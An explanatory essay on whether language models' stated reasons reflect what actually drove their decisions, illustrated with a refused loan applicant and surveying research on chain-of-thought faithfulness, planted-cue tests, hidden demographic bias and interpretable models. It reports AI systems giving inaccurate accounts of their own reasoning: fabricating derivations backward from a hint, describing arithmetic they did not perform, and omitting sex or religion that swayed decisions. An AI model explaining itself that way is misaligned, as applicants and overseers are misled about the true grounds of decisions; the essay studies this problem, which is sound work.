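A model can write out its reasoning before giving an answer, and that reasoning can still be a rationalization. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses cases in which the answer was already determined before the reasoning began. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model produced a derivation that ended in 4, but when the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backward from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8.

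The reasons a model gives after it has answered can be wrong too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. But when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

An applicant may not see the chain of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead.

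Barez and colleagues require faithful reasons to identify all the causally important factors and to describe correctly how these led to the decision. The reasons don't have to cover every internal step. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete reasons, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound reasons, which cite a factor that did not. Incomplete reasons could hide discrimination from the refused applicant, and unsound ones could lead her to pay off a debt that had no effect on the decision.

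### Planting a cue

Researchers can check for omissions by adding an influence themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that favors one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep the questions on which the answer changed to the option the cue favors.
4. They count how often the stated reasons name the cue, and correct for answers that would have changed by chance.

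In a 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their reasons. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues it was given about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

More recent small models do no better. In Luo and colleagues' test with 2,000 questions, the cue appeared in the reasons in about 22% of the relevant cases for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. The researchers also told the models to ignore any opinion in the question and decide on the evidence alone. When the cue still changed the answer, it appeared in the reasons less than 2% of the time. A lender that instructs its model to disregard irrelevant facts may therefore get reasons that omit those facts even though they still affect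 the decision.

The result also depends on whether one reads the chain of thought or the final answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and six kinds of cue. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports, based on keyword counts, that 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the cue, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. These figures are rough because a text can contain a keyword without giving the cue as a reason. But a person who sees only the final answer would probably miss much that the chain of thought contains.

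Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful a model is. The tests are also becoming less useful because planted cues sway newer models less often. A loan application rarely contains a professor's opinion, but it does contain a name, an age and perhaps a sex, any of which might influence the decision in the same way.

### The same debts, two decisions

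Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Matton and colleagues. Researchers asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations often included the applicants' skills and ages but never their sex. One response described the older woman's age as valuable experience.

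In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden influences in seven language models. The models had to decide whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to a university. The researchers used a language model to suggest characteristics that might affect the decisions, and produced two versions of each application that differed in only one of these characteristics. Where the two versions got different decisions, they checked whether the decisions tended to favour the same version and whether the models' reasons cited the characteristic. They counted an influence as hidden if at most 30% of the responses in those cases cited the characteristic.

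Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the refusal by treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved the other application, it said good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either explanation. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses in the cases where the decision changed.

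| Decision | Model | Hidden influence | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Sex | 5.1 points in favor of women |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Race | 5.1 points in favor of Black applicants |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnicity | 6.0 points in favor of minorities |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Command of English | 4.8 points in favor of proficient speakers |
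| University admission | QwQ-32B | Sex | 6.0 points in favor of women |
| University admission | Gemma 3 12B | Name | 5.8 points against white-sounding names |

These are among the largest effects, and the smallest was 1.5 points. All the hidden effects of sex favored women, and all those of race or ethnicity favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that other features of the test applications may have affected the direction of these effects. A man who was denied a loan because of his sex would also have a complaint, and he could not tell from the reasons he received that his sex had played a part.

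In many other cases, the models did cite the characteristic in their reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast did so most often of the seven models, mentioning one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of its reasons dismissed an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the researchers counted this as citing it. If the background did affect the decision, such a statement would be more misleading than not mentioning it.

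The seven models date from 2025, and the loan and university applications were synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to systems that lenders use now. Language models wrote the altered applications and judged whether the reasons cited a characteristic. The judging model agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Most of its errors were marking a characteristic as cited when the annotators had not, so the method probably missed some cases where a characteristic influenced the decision but the reasons didn't cite it.

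An applicant could hardly discover an influence of this size by herself. With a difference of 3.7 points, about 96 in 100 applicants might get the same decision either way. Even if her result changed when she changed the religion she stated, that could be a coincidence, because language models can give different answers to the same question. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the quality of models' explanations varies between demographic groups, so the applicant's group may also affect how good an explanation she gets.

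Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the reasons. Their method removes every fact that the model didn't give as a reason, then has it decide again without access to the original application or its first response. If the model gave only debts as the reason for a refusal, it isn't told the applicant's sex or religion when it makes the new decision. In the tests with planted cues, the correlation between a fact's real influence and how often the model gave it as a reason rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

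This is a promising way to make the stated reasons true, but it depends on a second language model to find and remove the right facts. A first name or a women's college could still reveal the applicant's sex. The method might also delete a fact in her favor, such as ten years of rent paid on time, because a short explanation didn't mention it.

### Predicting the next decision

Another test asks whether someone who reads the reasons can predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. It measures one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues count as part of understanding, and it works in two phases, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out:

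1. A predictor sees the original case, the model's answer and an altered case, and guesses the model's answer to the altered case.
2. The predictor sees the same information plus the model's reasons, and guesses again.

The researchers then run the model on the altered case to check the guesses. If they skipped the first phase, they might credit the reasons for predictions that anyone could have made without them.

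Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The cases came from seven datasets about matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave a company. The altered cases were real entries from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models served as predictors. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the reasons delivered:

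gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors are right 80% of the time without the reasons and 86% with them, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's reasons helped.

Most of this help did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors reasons written by a different model that had reached the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own reasons and 31.7% with another model's. The difference was smaller for the other families. The reasons seem to have helped mainly by stating considerations that many models would use in such a case.

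The reasons also sometimes misled the predictors. In about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the reasons. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

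In the income task, changing a person's sex or race did not make the reasons more likely to mislead. This is compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' findings, because a characteristic that changes four decisions in 100 barely affects how well a person can predict decisions on average, though it matters a great deal to those four people. A lender could therefore score well on this test and still hide discrimination.

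A model's reasons may help people predict its answers less than they help language models used in place of people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. When participants saw its reasons, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The reasons helped most when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct guess. When language models made the predictions, chains of thought were no more useful than justifications written after the answer.

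### Asking a follow-up question

The refused applicant might ask, "Would you have approved me without the credit card?" The model can generate an answer at once, but it does so without rerunning her application without the card, unless the lender has set the system up to do that. The clinic's chatbot had the same weakness, since its predictions about a changed test result did not bind what it would output if given that result.

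Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how well models can answer such questions about themselves. They showed a model one of its own responses, asked whether a certain change to the prompt would have changed it, and then made the change to check. Two models improved considerably after training on such questions, but only to about the level of an outside model that had read the same exchange. Models trained on their own behavior also predicted that behavior no better than other models trained on the same data. This suggests that the applicant would get an answer about as accurate as a well-informed outsider's guess. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage from self-knowledge, but they tested reasons given by larger models without special training.

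Models trained to explain their behavior in free text gave explanations that helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because many of the confident claims in them about what would change the response were wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity gave the predictors no advantage over reading the exchange.

Running the model on an altered case is more reliable than asking it what it would decide, and is often cheap. An automated investigation by Karvonen and colleagues typically made 5 to 15 changes to a prompt, sampled many responses to each, and cost about $1 to $2 in total. A lender could connect its chatbot to a similar procedure, so that when an applicant asked about the card, the lender's system would rerun the case several times without it. The chatbot would then answer with the test results, which is close to the right to query that Stewart proposes.

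### What fluent reasons do to readers

A loan officer using the model must decide when to reject its advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a similar task, in which 320 people judged whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

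The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, which would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not make people more accurate. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down.

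Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text. Their participants had finished high school and judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
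| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' results, the two-sided arguments helped people both to accept correct answers and to reject wrong ones. The summaries did too, though by less, and the full chain of thought raised acceptance of correct answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones. The paper nonetheless concludes that only the two-sided arguments helped with both. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The two-sided format is worth testing in a larger trial, especially with loan officers, who could use an argument against the model's recommendation as a reason to open the file.

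The participants' impressions were a poor guide to where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, they rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model had written the argument after the fact, so it could not be a record of how the first model had reached its answer. The refused applicant might likewise prefer a well-written justification to a messier but more accurate one.

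*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that people's trust in a model's reasoning depends mainly on whether they agree with its verdict, and that those who agree notice fewer errors. A loan officer who already doubts an applicant may therefore be less likely to spot a flaw in the model's reasons for refusing the loan.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school logic questions showed that the effect is not always harmful, but readers of a logic question can check the reasoning for themselves. A loan officer can check whether an applicant has two debts, but not whether those debts caused the model to reject her application.

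These experiments can't show whether conversation helps people find errors, because none of them let people question the model. A loan officer might expose a contradiction by asking about a similar applicant. But the model's answers might also persuade him to drop a justified doubt, and Marusich and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in conversation than people were. Researchers could test this by giving one group a fixed explanation, letting another ask questions, and comparing how many wrong recommendations each group rejects.

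### A language model with readable concepts

Developers could build a model whose outputs they can trace, instead of asking a model for its reasons. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand and used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. They then placed a layer of these concepts between the main network and the part that chooses the next word.

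The model's score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so the list of contributions is part of the calculation that produces the word, unlike a paragraph of reasons. If the model output "refused", a developer could look up how much a concept such as financial strain had contributed, then strengthen or suppress the concept and see what changed. The developer could also trace the output to parts of the prompt and to similar training data.

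Madsen and colleagues wanted to show that adding concepts to a model need not make it much weaker. Steerling-8B, whose concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments, adding concepts did not weaken larger models more than smaller ones, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately.

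The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. An ordinary neural network still determines how strongly each concept is active, so the applicant might learn that financial strain counted against her without learning that the model inferred it from her having both a card and a loan. Some of the model's output also comes from a part of the layer without named concepts, so a list of concepts could miss an influence on the decision. Good benchmark results show that the model is capable, but not that a loan officer or an applicant could use such a list to find a mistake. An auditor is more likely to benefit at first, for example by suppressing a concept related to religion and checking whether any loan decisions change.
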